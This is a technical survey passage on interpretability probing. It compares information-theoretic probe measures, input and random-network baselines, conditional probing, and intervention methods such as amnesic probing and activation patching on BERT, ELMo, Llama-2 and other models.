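Hewitt and colleagues replied to Pimentel and colleagues in 2021 that estimating mutual information was never the goal of probing. A code that gives every sentence its own arbitrary number has as much mutual information with parts of speech as BERT's activations do, but is far less useful. Hewitt and colleagues recommend measuring usable information and treating the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the network stores the feature. For example, fitting a linear probe tests whether the feature lies along a direction in the activations. They deliberately don't say which V is right.

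The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pimentel and colleagues proved that perfect probes reveal facts about language and nothing about BERT, and they ended by urging the field to define "ease of extraction". Usable information is one such definition. A probe used to find where a network computes a feature must have limited power, and the result depends on those limits.

### Counting the labels and the running time

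Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needs far more examples. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort in bits. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as short a message as possible. A good probe lets her encode the labels in fewer bits, but Bob needs the probe too, so the message must also describe it.

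In one method, Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly, using fewer bits for weights that need less precision. In the other, the online code, she sends the first batch of labels uncompressed. She and Bob each train the same probe on that batch, and Alice uses it to compress the next one. They then retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels with two equally common values, and Alice sends the first 100 at one bit each. At one layer, the probe learns the feature from those 100, and each remaining label takes 0.1 bits, so the total is 100 + 90 = 190 bits. At another layer, each of the next 400 labels takes 0.8 bits, and only the last 500 take 0.1 bits each. The total is 100 + 320 + 50 = 470 bits, even though both probes end up equally good.

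Voita and Titov applied the online code to ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Code length, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed word vectors) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags take 75% more bits to send. The code length reflects the pattern that parts of speech follow across words, while accuracy does not. Code length and selectivity rank layers 1 and 2 differently, since real tags take fewer bits at layer 1 but selectivity is higher at layer 2. They measure different things, so a claim that one layer "best represents" parts of speech needs to specify the measure.

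Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, make the amount of data part of the definition. They imagine an agent that starts with prior beliefs and updates them on N labelled examples, d_N:

I_θ(R→T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N)

Each term is the cross-entropy of the agent's predictions, without and with the activity. As N grows, this Bayesian mutual information approaches the usable information for the agent's class of models, or the true mutual information if the class includes the true relationship. With little data it can be negative. For example, suppose an agent believes that two unrelated coins match two thirds of the time. Seeing one coin raises the cross-entropy of the agent's predictions for the other from 1 bit to 1.085 bits, so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits. Pimentel and Cotterell found the same effect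 with real activations. When labels were scarce, BERT's large vectors led the probe to overfit, and it did worse than a probe that ignored them.

Bayesian mutual information can also rise when a network processes its input, which fits Turgeman and Tirer's theory of learning from limited training data. In their model, the benefit of processing is zero with no labels, peaks at some intermediate number and approaches zero as the number of labels grows without limit. This benefit can shrink slowly. With 10,000 training examples, cutting 2,000 coordinates to 1,000 still reduced the error rate by about 5% in relative terms.

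They also tested this with real networks by adding noise to small photographs and training an image classifier on them, with and without a denoising network in front. The denoiser can't add information about what a noisy photograph shows, but it reduced the classifier's errors, and the benefit again rose and then fell as the training set grew. The denoiser had learned from 15,000 separate clean images, so the classifier had less to learn from its own labels.

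Researchers can check whether a deeper layer helps a probe in this way by training the probes on more labels. If the gap between two layers closes, the deeper layer mainly made the feature learnable from fewer labels. If the gap levels off above zero, the layers differ in what that class of probe can read from them. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, the probe on the first layer was still near chance with 100,000 labels, so a shortage of labels is probably not the main reason for its poor accuracy.

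Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, limit the observer's running time. Among all programs that finish within T steps, they choose the one that minimizes

(length of the program) + (average number of bits needed to encode the data with it)

The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with this much time can learn. The length of the second part is the time-bounded entropy, the amount of information that still looks random to that observer. Voita and Titov use the same kind of two-part message, but without an explicit time limit.

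In this framework, a deterministic process can create information. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short random key into a long string that no fast program can tell from random bits. If it turns a 128-bit key into a million bits, the string's Shannon entropy is still 128 bits, but Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is close to its full length if the generator is secure.

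They also show when this can't happen. If a short, fast program can undo a processing step, the step adds at most about that program's length to the total, for an observer with enough extra time to run it. Similar accounting applies to an early probe made of a late probe and the layers before it. The early probe has to store those layers' weights and have time to run them, so a limit on its size or running time can rule it out.

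In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues measured the gap between true and usable information directly. They used Rule 30, a simple procedure that updates each cell in a row of black and white cells according to its own color and those of its two neighbors. They trained transformers to predict the row after eight updates from the starting row, and to predict the starting row from the final one. The loss reached the lowest value that Shannon's theory allows in the forward direction but stayed above that limit in reverse, because there is no known efficient way to run Rule 30 backward.

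### Probes built like the model's own parts

If V should reflect what the rest of the network could extract, one option is to give the probe the same form as the component that receives the activations, as *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2022) proposes. A linear probe is then the right choice for the last layer of a network like ResNet-50, where a linear readout produces the output. At earlier layers of a transformer, the next component is an attention head or an MLP, and a linear probe may understate what that component can extract.

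They built a syntax probe as an attention head. For each pair of words, the head multiplies one word's vector by a key matrix K and the other's by a query matrix Q, compares the results and converts them into attention weights. Training adjusts only K and Q. The attention weights serve as the strengths of possible grammatical links between words. A parse is a tree of these links. Its probability is the product of its links' weights, divided by the sum of such products over all possible trees for the sentence.

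The English sentences in the data contained an estimated 31.2 bits of information about their parse trees. The attention probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, each time from a middle layer. A more restricted probe with K equal to Q, similar to those in earlier work, extracted at most 23 bits. So the earlier probes had underestimated how much syntax an attention head could get from these activations.

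But this kind of probe has newly trained weights, so it shows what an attention head could extract, not what the model's own heads extract. When Pimentel and colleagues put the weights from BERT's heads into the same formula, none of the heads produced trees that closely resembled the correct parses. BERT may spread syntax over several heads or not use it for attention at all.

### When a linear probe reads the answer to a hard problem

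Some people defend linear probes by arguing that if a problem is hard and a weighted sum of a model's activations gives the answer, the model must have done the hard computation, because a weighted sum couldn't. This argument is strongest for encryption. Suppose a model receives only encrypted texts, and a linear probe at layer 10 can identify the topics of texts that neither the model nor the probe has seen. Ordinary probes can't read the topic from the encrypted text, so the model has almost certainly done something equivalent to at least part of the decryption.

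Most probing studies are further from this ideal, and the argument can fail even when the problem is hard in general, because the examples in the dataset may be easy. Negation requires XOR only if the dataset contains both positive and negative adjectives, each with and without "not". If "not terrible" is missing, the positive cases are those with a positive adjective and no "not", and a linear probe on the input can classify the remaining three phrases perfectly. The robot-control model that Bhardwaj and colleagues studied had a similar problem, because the images showed the robot's progress whatever the instruction was.

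A linear probe can also do part of the computation itself. Suppose a layer receives 20 bits and outputs them along with the product of every pair, 190 products in all. For any two bits, a XOR b equals a + b − 2ab, so a linear probe can learn the XOR of any pair it gets labels for, and it will be right on new inputs. The layer computed all 190 products, and only the researcher's labels picked out one pair, so it would be misleading to say that the layer had computed the XOR of, for example, the third and seventeenth bits. Activations with thousands of entries contain many such incidental combinations, and training the probe searches through them for one that predicts the labels.

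The model may also have recalled the product of two numbers that appeared together in its training text, or copied the result from reasoning it has already written down. A probe would succeed in both cases, even though the model did not do the multiplication in the layers below. New problems that the model can't have memorized rule out recall, and probing before the model starts to write rules out copying.

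Even if none of these explanations applies, the argument shows only that the network decrypted the text by layer 10, not that layer 10 decrypted it. Layer 3 could have finished the decryption, and later layers could have passed the text along.

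## Comparing a layer with the input, the layer before it and an untrained network

To check whether a layer made a feature readable or received it in readable form, researchers can train the same kind of probe elsewhere and compare the scores. The input is the easiest place to start. If a probe can already read the feature there, the layer's processing isn't needed to explain why a probe on that layer succeeds.

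### The input baseline

Before the negation test, Leung ran an easier one on Gemma 3 1B. He trained probes to separate prompts with positive adjectives from prompts with negative ones, using different adjectives in the 144 training prompts and the 48 test prompts. The probe on the embedding classified every test prompt correctly, before any attention or MLP had run. Accuracy stayed at 100% through most of the network and fell to between 96% and 98% in the deepest layers. Someone who had probed only layer 10 might have concluded that Gemma computes sentiment by that layer.

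Using new adjectives didn't prevent this, because words like "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar embeddings. Gemma learned those embeddings from text, so its training did produce the information about sentiment. But the network retrieves it from a lookup table, without any further computation on the prompt.

In the negation test, the probe scored 50% at the embedding and then 59%, 64%, 56%, 73%, 88%, 97%, 98% and 100% at layers 1 to 8. With 64 test prompts, chance alone can easily produce scores from 38% to 62%, so the clear rise begins around layer 4. A classifier given only which tokens a prompt contained also scored at chance. This is one person's small study with prompts built from templates, and ordinary writing reverses the meaning of adjectives in many other ways ("hardly wonderful", "anything but terrible").

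The 50% baseline shows only that a linear probe on the input would not have done as well. Under the data processing inequality, a nonlinear probe could still find the answer in the embeddings.

For many features, the input baseline is well above chance, and the question is how much a later layer improves on it. Pimentel and colleagues call this improvement the gain. With B for a word's fixed vector and R for BERT's vector for the same word in its sentence,

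gain = H(T|B) − H(T|R)

The table gives their estimates as a share of the label's entropy. They used two kinds of fixed vector: fastText vectors, which are learned from a large amount of text and are similar for words that appear in similar contexts, and a "one-hot" baseline, which only identifies the word. Dependency labels name the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object.

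| Language | Parts of speech, gain over fastText | Parts of speech, gain over one-hot | Dependency labels, gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | −2.0% | 14.0% | 3.1% |
| Czech | 0.5% | 7.6% | 4.1% |
| English | 4.4% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| Finnish | −2.0% | 17.1% | 2.2% |
| Indonesian | −0.8% | 8.0% | 8.6% |
| Korean | 8.8% | 27.0% | 8.7% |
| Marathi | 4.4% | 23.2% | 6.5% |
| Tamil | −3.5% | 31.4% | 1.6% |
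| Telugu | −0.1% | 18.6% | 6.2% |
| Turkish | −4.2% | 17.1% | 1.2% |
| Urdu | 2.8% | 6.9% | 8.0% |

Six of the gains over fastText for parts of speech are negative, although the true gain can't be if BERT's vectors are unique. The difference comes from the probes, which fall short of the true information by different amounts:

estimated gain = true gain + shortfall of the fastText probe − shortfall of the BERT probe

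In Turkish the estimate is −0.13 bits, so the probe on BERT must underestimate the information in its representation by at least 0.13 bits more than the probe on fastText does.

BERT's measured gain depends heavily on the baseline. In Tamil, the gain is 31.4% over one-hot vectors and −3.5% over fastText. The Tamil probes had only 6,329 training words, and a one-hot vector gives a probe no information about a word that wasn't among them. Information about individual words, which fastText vectors already contain, can account for the entire 31.4%. The best fixed vectors available are therefore the right baseline for measuring what BERT gets from the sentence.

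### Classifiers that read only the text

When the label applies to a whole text, researchers often train a classifier directly on the words. They usually use TF-IDF, which describes a text by how often each word (and sometimes each pair of adjacent words) occurs in it, giving less weight to words that appear in many texts. A logistic regression then predicts the label from these numbers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the text classifier and a constant guess of the most common label.

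Many probes beat a baseline built from the input by less than their raw scores suggest. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) probed for ten emotions, so chance was 10%. The probe at layer 11 was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for TF-IDF and 54.5% for a probe on the embedding. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested probes for detecting answers that tell users what they want to hear. For Gemma 3 12B, word counts alone gave an AUC of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions, and the probes' AUC was only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes beat word counts by 0.03 to 0.08.

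*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) used linear probes to predict the state of file locks from the activations of Qwen3-8B while it worked as an agent. The probes' average accuracy was 0.79, against 0.77 for TF-IDF, which uses weighted word counts from the text, and the uncertainty range for the difference included zero. A program that replayed the commands was more accurate than both, so the text contained more information about the locks than either the probes or TF-IDF extracted.

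Probes have a clearer advantage over text classifiers when the label depends on how words combine. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), the AUC for sentiment was 0.97 with activations and 0.83 with TF-IDF. The paper attributes the gap to sarcasm and phrases like "not bad". Its TF-IDF classifier counted pairs of adjacent words, so it could have learned "not bad" as a unit, but not a negation missing from its training data. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) found that probes for steps in a model's reasoning beat text classifiers overall in three models. The main exception was the step of breaking a problem into parts, where word counts did slightly better because models introduce that step with stock phrases.

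A stronger text-only baseline applies another language model to the text. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) predicted, before a model had written anything, whether its written reasoning would solve a math problem. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time, and compared a small neural network on the model's activations with a BERT classifier given the prompt.

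| Model and problems | BERT on the text | Probe on the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, algebra | 53.5% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chinese school exams | 66.2% | 69.1% |
| Mistral 7B, algebra | 60.1% | 64.7% |
| Mistral 7B, olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Chinese school exams | 65.5% | 67.1% |

The probe did better than BERT in all six cases, by 1.6 to 7.3 points. Each test set had about 1,000 problems, and Afzal and colleagues appear to have reported the best of 33 layers, so the smallest gaps could be luck. Once the models had started writing, BERT sometimes did better. After Mistral had written 60% of each algebra solution, BERT was right 67.8% of the time and the probe 65.8%. When Mistral failed on these problems, it often wrote that the question or the answer options must be wrong, and BERT may have used this to predict failure.

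Success is easier to predict from Llama's activations than from BERT's representation of the text. Afzal and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information about intermediate calculations that BERT can't get from the text, but the comparison doesn't establish this. The models always chose the most probable token, so the prompt alone determines whether they will succeed. BERT is a much smaller and older model, and Llama may be better at recognizing hard problems, which it could do without having begun the calculation.

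### Maps made of word associations

Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) gave Llama-2 the names of places and historical figures and trained linear probes on its activations. The probes accounted for 88 to 91% of the variance in latitude and longitude (an R² of 0.88 to 0.91) and 79 to 84% of the variance in year of death. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence that the model learns something more coherent than superficial statistics.

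Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which record only what other words each word tends to appear with. Linear probes on the average of the word vectors in each name reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) found that static vectors often located cities better than BERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2, though the models were typically off by 2,500 to 5,000 kilometers.

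Gurnee and Tegmark had started at layer 1, so Barenholtz also supplied the missing input baseline, using the smallest version of Llama-2.

| What the probe reads | R² for latitude / longitude | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe static word vectors | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B, embedding of the name's last token | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama-2-7B, average embedding of the name's tokens | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.52 |
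| Llama-2-7B, layer 24 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Nothing but the true country or century | 0.96 / 0.97 | 1.00 |

The last token of a name is often only a fragment of a word, so the average of all the name's token embeddings is a fairer baseline. Probes still predict location and date far better from layer 24 than from this average. The layers in between therefore make both much easier to decode, and combining the name's tokens can't be the only reason.

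In the table's bottom row, a guess based only on a place's country is more accurate than a probe on Llama-2's activations, so a probe can get a high R² just by sorting names into countries. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for GloVe. Barenholtz argues that richer word associations could also account for most of the sorting by country, since places in one country share a language, institutions and neighbors.

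To test this, he used static vectors for Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name. On the items that had such vectors, R² was 0.79 for both coordinates and 0.80 for year of death, against 0.89, 0.90 and 0.82 for Llama-2. But each of these vectors already belongs to a specific place or person, while Llama-2 has to infer which one is meant from the name. Llama-2's median error was also much smaller, at 758 kilometers against 2,448. Barenholtz concludes only that a probe's accuracy on new names isn't enough to show that language models have a map, not that they lack one. The largest model he tested was Llama-2-7B.

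### Networks with random weights

A layer can beat the input baseline even in an untrained network. Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on a small network for recognizing handwritten digits before training the network itself. Its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, and the first ReLU had the biggest effect.

The XOR problem shows how random weights can help. Suppose a unit with arbitrary weights computes h = max(0, 0.7a + 0.4b − 0.5), and a and b are kept alongside it, as they would be in a residual stream. The unit gives 0.2 for (a, b) = (1, 0), 0.6 for (1, 1) and 0 for the other two inputs. The weighted sum 2a + b − 5h equals a XOR b for all four inputs. Almost any other weights would work, as long as the unit is on for some of the four inputs and off for others.

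This random layer computes XOR in the sense that it makes XOR available in a form that the input didn't have. So comparing a layer with an untrained network tests whether training is responsible for a feature being available, not whether the layer computes it.

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) makes the comparison for LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time and updates a vector as it goes. Zhang and Bowman probed for parts of speech and for supertags, 1,327 categories that describe how a word combines with the words around it. The table shows accuracy at the first layer for probes trained on all the labelled sentences and on 1% of them.

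| | Parts of speech, all labels | Parts of speech, 1% | Supertags, all labels | Supertags, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the word's most frequent tag | 89.9% | 81.8% | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| Untrained LSTM | 93.7% | 74.5% | 85.4% | 60.9% |
| LSTM trained as a language model | 96.7% | 94.8% | 93.0% | 83.9% |

When probes were trained on all the labels, the untrained network scored only 3 points below the trained one on parts of speech and 8 points below on supertags. With 1% of the labels, it did worse than guessing each word's usual tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the random network's running vector identifies the neighboring words, so a probe with enough labels can memorize which tags go with which combinations of words. They tested this by training probes to predict the words at nearby positions, and the probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one.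 The trained network therefore has a larger lead with few labels because it has organized words by grammar, which leaves the probe less to memorize.

Accuracy also varied with depth in the untrained network. For parts of speech, it was 93.7% at the first layer and 90.5% at the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same order in nearly all their trained networks. The architecture alone is enough to produce this order, but someone who had looked only at the trained networks might have attributed it to what they had learned.

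Random networks remain a strong baseline for transformers. In *SAEBench* (2025), probes on the residual stream were right 94% of the time for a trained model and 84% for a random one. A similar problem affects sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features that are each rarely active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that automatic interpretability ratings of these features were about the same for trained and random transformers in many settings, and they recommend routinely running a randomized baseline.

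### Choosing labels and test items

Some researchers try to block shortcuts by removing the words that name the label. In one study that Barenholtz rechecked, a language model wrote stories about characters' emotions without using the emotion's name or a synonym. The original stories weren't public, so he used stories another researcher had generated with the same instructions. Averaged static word vectors predicted the right emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of new stories, compared with about 8% for guessing. A story about grief shares much of its vocabulary with other stories about grief, even if the word "grief" never appears. He then removed every comment containing an emotion word or a synonym from a set of Reddit comments, and the average AUC fell by only about 0.01.

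Leung's negation prompts are harder to classify with a shortcut, because no single word in them predicts the label. A classifier that counts word pairs could still memorize "not terrible", so the test prompts should use adjectives that the training prompts don't contain.

Well-chosen comparison items can also show what a network adds. Barenholtz rechecked a study that separated sentences about pain from sentences about fear, sadness and neutral events in 25 language models. Averaged static word vectors separated them with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, not far below the models' 0.91 to 1.00. When the comparison was with intense but pleasant experiences, the static vectors' AUC was only 0.66 to 0.71. The original study reports that all 25 models still separated pain from these experiences, so the models clearly have something that the static vectors lack.

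A probe can also be tested on kinds of items that were absent from its training set. With a random split, a probe tested on Lyon has probably been trained on dozens of other French towns. Barenholtz therefore left out one continent at a time. Probes on every representation he tried, including Llama-2's, then predicted the missing continents' coordinates less accurately than always guessing the average. When he left out whole periods of history, the probe on Llama-2 reached an R² of 0.19 for year of death, compared with 0.78 on a random split, and the R² for the word vectors was below zero.

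These failures are hard to interpret, because a linear probe may not extrapolate even if the network has a good map. A probe trained without the Americas has almost no training examples that far west. For year of death, Llama-2's median error was 509 years when the earliest period was held out and 337 when the latest was, compared with 97 to 133 for the three middle periods. Holding out a middle period is an easier test, though a probe can still keep its errors small by guessing a date near the average. Barenholtz suggests using items whose true location or date differs from what a reader would guess from their names.

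### Subtracting a baseline or conditioning on it

Subtracting the baseline's score from the layer's score can hide what a layer contributes, because later layers also lose information. Suppose a label has four equally common values. A word's fixed vector narrows them down to two, and a later layer has the information needed to choose between those two but has lost the information in the fixed vector. Each vector alone gives a probe 1 bit, so the difference is zero, even though the layer supplies the second bit needed to identify the label.

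Hewitt and colleagues solve this by giving the probe both vectors. With B for the baseline and R for the layer,

subtraction: score(R) − score(B)

conditional probing: score(B and R together) − score(B)

In the example, the two vectors together give 2 bits, so the conditional gain is 1 bit. If the score is the negative of the cross-entropy, this gain estimates a conditional version of usable information:

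I_V(R→T | B) = H_V(T|B) − H_V(T|B,R)

The conditional gain can be much larger than the information a probe extracts from the layer alone. A logistic probe extracts about 0.13 bits about a XOR b from the random unit h, none from the inputs a and b, and the full bit from all three together. Subtracting the input probe's result from the layer probe's therefore gives a gain of 0.13 bits for h, while conditional probing gives 1 bit, because adding h to the input makes a XOR b linearly decodable.

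Hewitt and colleagues used both methods on ELMo, with linear probes and ELMo's fixed word vectors as the baseline. The results are in bits.

| Feature | Subtraction, layer 1 / layer 2 | Conditional probing, layer 1 / layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.22 / 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.87 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.25 / 0.24 |
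| Sentiment | 0.18 / 0.13 | 0.17 / 0.13 |

For parts of speech, conditioning halves the gap between the layers, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so half of layer 2's apparent weakness came from losing information that the fixed vectors still had. The sentiment row gives an idea of the measurement error, because the conditional gain at layer 1 is 0.01 smaller than the unconditional gain. It should never be smaller, since a probe with both vectors can ignore the baseline.

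In RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech decays in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available in the embedding decays, while the part that comes from context stays readable much deeper into the network. For dependency labels, conditioning reduced the differences between layers, and for names and sentiment it changed nothing.

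Conditioning can also use the network as the baseline. When Barenholtz gave the probe static word vectors in addition to Llama-2's activations, R² rose by at most 0.01. A linear probe can therefore get from Llama-2's activations nearly all the information about places and dates that it could get from the word vectors.

### Conditioning on the layer before

A feature that becomes readable at layer 2 and stays readable will look like a contribution of layer 9 too, if the baseline is always the embedding. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, therefore compared each layer with the one just below it:

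gain of layer i = accuracy(layers i−1 and i together) − accuracy(layer i−1)

In seven 12-layer BERT models, each for a different language, probes were trained to find a word's syntactic parent, meaning the word it depends on. On average, the probes were most accurate at about layer 6, but the largest gain came at about layer 2. The first three layers supplied 67% of the total gain for parents and 61% for grandparents. Syntax was therefore easiest to read in the middle of these networks, even though most of the improvement happened in earlier layers.

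The layer where accuracy peaks and the layer with the largest gain can put features in opposite orders. Kunz and Kuhlmann expected a word's unusual part-of-speech tags to emerge later than its usual one, because a network needs context to recognize them. Accuracy for the unusual tags did peak later in all seven models, but their largest gain came earlier on average, at layer 1.3 compared with 2.1 for the usual tags. Individual models differed so much that they question how far any of these orderings generalize.

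Copying neighboring words would produce a large gain at layer 1, because that is the first layer where attention can bring them into a word's vector, and the baseline there contains only the word itself. The probes had 64 hidden units, so layer 1 may have only needed to copy in a neighbor for the probe to infer the grammar. A baseline that included the neighbors' embeddings would help to settle this. Kunz and Kuhlmann also warn that residual connections let information skip layers. If a feature became hard to read at one layer and easy again at the next, their measure would count its return as new information.

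Pham, Nishiyama and colleagues (2021), in *Distillation of Regional Activity Reveals Hidden Content of Neural Information*, tried something similar with fMRI recordings of five people, but took information away where conditional probing adds it. They predicted each voxel in one visual area from a weighted sum of the voxels in another, subtracted the prediction, and decoded features of the picture from what was left:

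remainder = activity in the area − activity predicted from the other area

When people looked at pictures, subtracting the activity predicted from V1 made the general layout of a scene easier to decode from the fusiform face area, a higher area that responds strongly to faces. Subtracting the activity predicted from the face area also made the layout easier to decode from V1, but by much less. When people only imagined the pictures, the subtraction made decoding worse in both areas.

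Removing information can improve decoding here because the remainder is a weighted sum of recordings from both areas, and a linear decoder with access to both could do the subtraction itself. Pham and colleagues interpret the part they removed as signals that travel up or down the visual pathway. That part would also include any noise the two areas share, for example from head movements, and removing noise makes decoding easier whatever the brain is doing. Their significance tests treat 100 picture features from each of five people as 500 separate measurements, which probably makes the effects look more certain than they are.

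Barenholtz did the same kind of subtraction on Llama-2, with a control. Removing what static word vectors could linearly predict eliminated at most a third of the variance in the activations, but lowered the R² for coordinates from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions had almost no effect. So the directions that Llama-2 shares with the word vectors matter particularly for reading location, though both kinds of vector also encode the country, and this country information may be most of what they share.

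### Reading a depth profile

A depth profile shows where a feature becomes readable to one kind of probe, but the rise at that layer may depend on earlier computation that didn't change the curve. Suppose an adjective's vector initially contains only a, which marks the adjective as positive. In layer 1, attention copies b, which marks a preceding "not", into the same vector. In layer 2, the MLP adds the unit h. A logistic probe on this vector gets 0 bits about the combined sentiment at the embedding, 0 bits after layer 1 and 1 bit after layer 2. The feature becomes readable at layer 2 only because layer 1 put a and b in the same vector. A probe on the average over all positions, like Leung's, cannot detect that move because b was in the average from the start.

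Leung's negation probe is right on every test prompt from layer 8 on, so its accuracy can't show whether later layers make the feature clearer or start to lose it. He suggests using harder or noisier examples so that accuracy has room to change.

The curve also has only one point per layer, and each layer of Gemma contains several attention heads and an MLP. The rise from 56% to 88% between layers 3 and 5 could come from a single head, an MLP that uses an earlier head's output, or many small changes that add up in a direction the probe can use. Leung leaves this question to activation patching, which copies a component's activity from one prompt into another. If one head carries the negation, replacing its output on "not terrible" with its output on "terrible" should make the later layers treat the adjective as negative again.

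## Testing by intervention whether a layer computes the feature

Researchers intervene on a network by changing some of its activity while it runs and measuring what happens downstream. In activation patching, they replace activations. They also often remove a feature from the activations or disable a component.

### Removing, replacing and disabling

Amnesic probing deletes a feature and checks whether the network gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used it to study which features BERT needs when it predicts words. They first trained a linear probe for a feature, such as part of speech, on BERT's last layer. If the probe reads a single direction w of length 1, the deletion is

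x′ = x − (w·x)w

Now w·x′ is zero for every input, so this probe can no longer detect the feature. A newly trained probe can usually still find it in other directions, so they deleted those too, repeating this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from what was left.

Deleting directions can make a model's predictions worse whatever information those directions contain, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions as a control. In the experiment below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it was right 94% of the time when nothing was deleted.

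| Feature | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions deleted | Word prediction without the feature | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Parts of speech, 45 types | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Parts of speech, 12 types | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
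| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94% | 94% |

BERT's last layer clearly depends on something in the part-of-speech directions, but not on the directions that mark phrase boundaries, although a probe can decode those boundaries well. Across the six features, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the harm that deletion caused. We can conclude little from the dependency row, because deleting 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors ruins them regardless of which directions are deleted.

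The deleted directions may also contain information about other features. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its output step. Accuracy recovered to 97% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for dependency labels, so the deletion for dependency labels had also removed other information.

Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from another input, rather than deleting it. To test a head for negation, a researcher saves its output at the word "terrible" in "The meal was quite terrible", then runs "The meal was not terrible" with the saved output in place of the head's own at the same word. The rest of the network runs as usual. If the network now classifies the meal as bad, the head's output affects the judgment. Repeating this for other components, layers and positions shows which activations affect it.

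Disabling a component is simpler. The researcher sets the output of a head, a neuron or a whole layer to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and compares the network's performance before and after. This also needs a control, because a neuron might matter for negation in particular or for nearly everything the network does, and only a test on inputs unrelated to negation can distinguish the two.

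### Destroying the retina abolishes object recognition

Someone who loses both retinas can no longer recognize anything by sight. This shows that the rest of the visual system needs what the retina supplies, not that the retina recognizes objects. Interventions on a network have the same problem. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that even when an intervention proves that a feature matters to a network, it does not identify the mechanism that processes the feature.

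We can see this in the small XOR network with the random unit from the previous section. After its one layer, the stream contains a, b and h = max(0, 0.7a + 0.4b − 0.5), and the output is 2a + b − 5h, which equals a XOR b. If we set a to zero in the input, h is always zero and the output is just b, which is right for half of the inputs. The intervention stops the network from computing XOR, although the input layer computes nothing.

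This problem is clearest when patching replaces the whole residual stream. When Qasim and colleagues did this, the answer changed at every layer, including the first, where the patch amounts to replacing the prompt.

Elazar and colleagues also deleted features from individual layers of BERT and let the later layers run. Deleting information about the 12 parts of speech had the largest effect at layer 11, where it lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points more than deleting random directions did. They took such results to reveal which layers are "actually responsible for processing properties". But layer 11 may only pass on part-of-speech information that earlier layers computed and the output step depends on.

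Another of their experiments supports this reading. When they deleted part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers and trained new probes on the layers above, the probes scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. The drop was 17 to 46 points when they deleted it from a layer in the second half of the network. Early deletions may do less harm because more layers remain to restore the feature, so the size of the drop doesn't show where the network first computed it.

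### Changing only what the layer adds

A sharper test is possible because a transformer layer adds its output f(x) to its input x. An edit to x removes what earlier layers supplied, and it also changes f(x), because the layer now works from a damaged input. To isolate the layer's own contribution, we have to leave x alone and change only what the layer adds:

x(next) = x + f(x*)

Here x* comes from a matched input with the opposite value of the feature. We could also replace f(x) with its average over many inputs. Either way, x still contains everything that earlier layers supplied. If a newly trained probe reads the feature as well as it could before the replacement, the layer wasn't needed to make the feature readable. If it does no better than a probe trained on x alone, the layer's output was responsible for the improvement.

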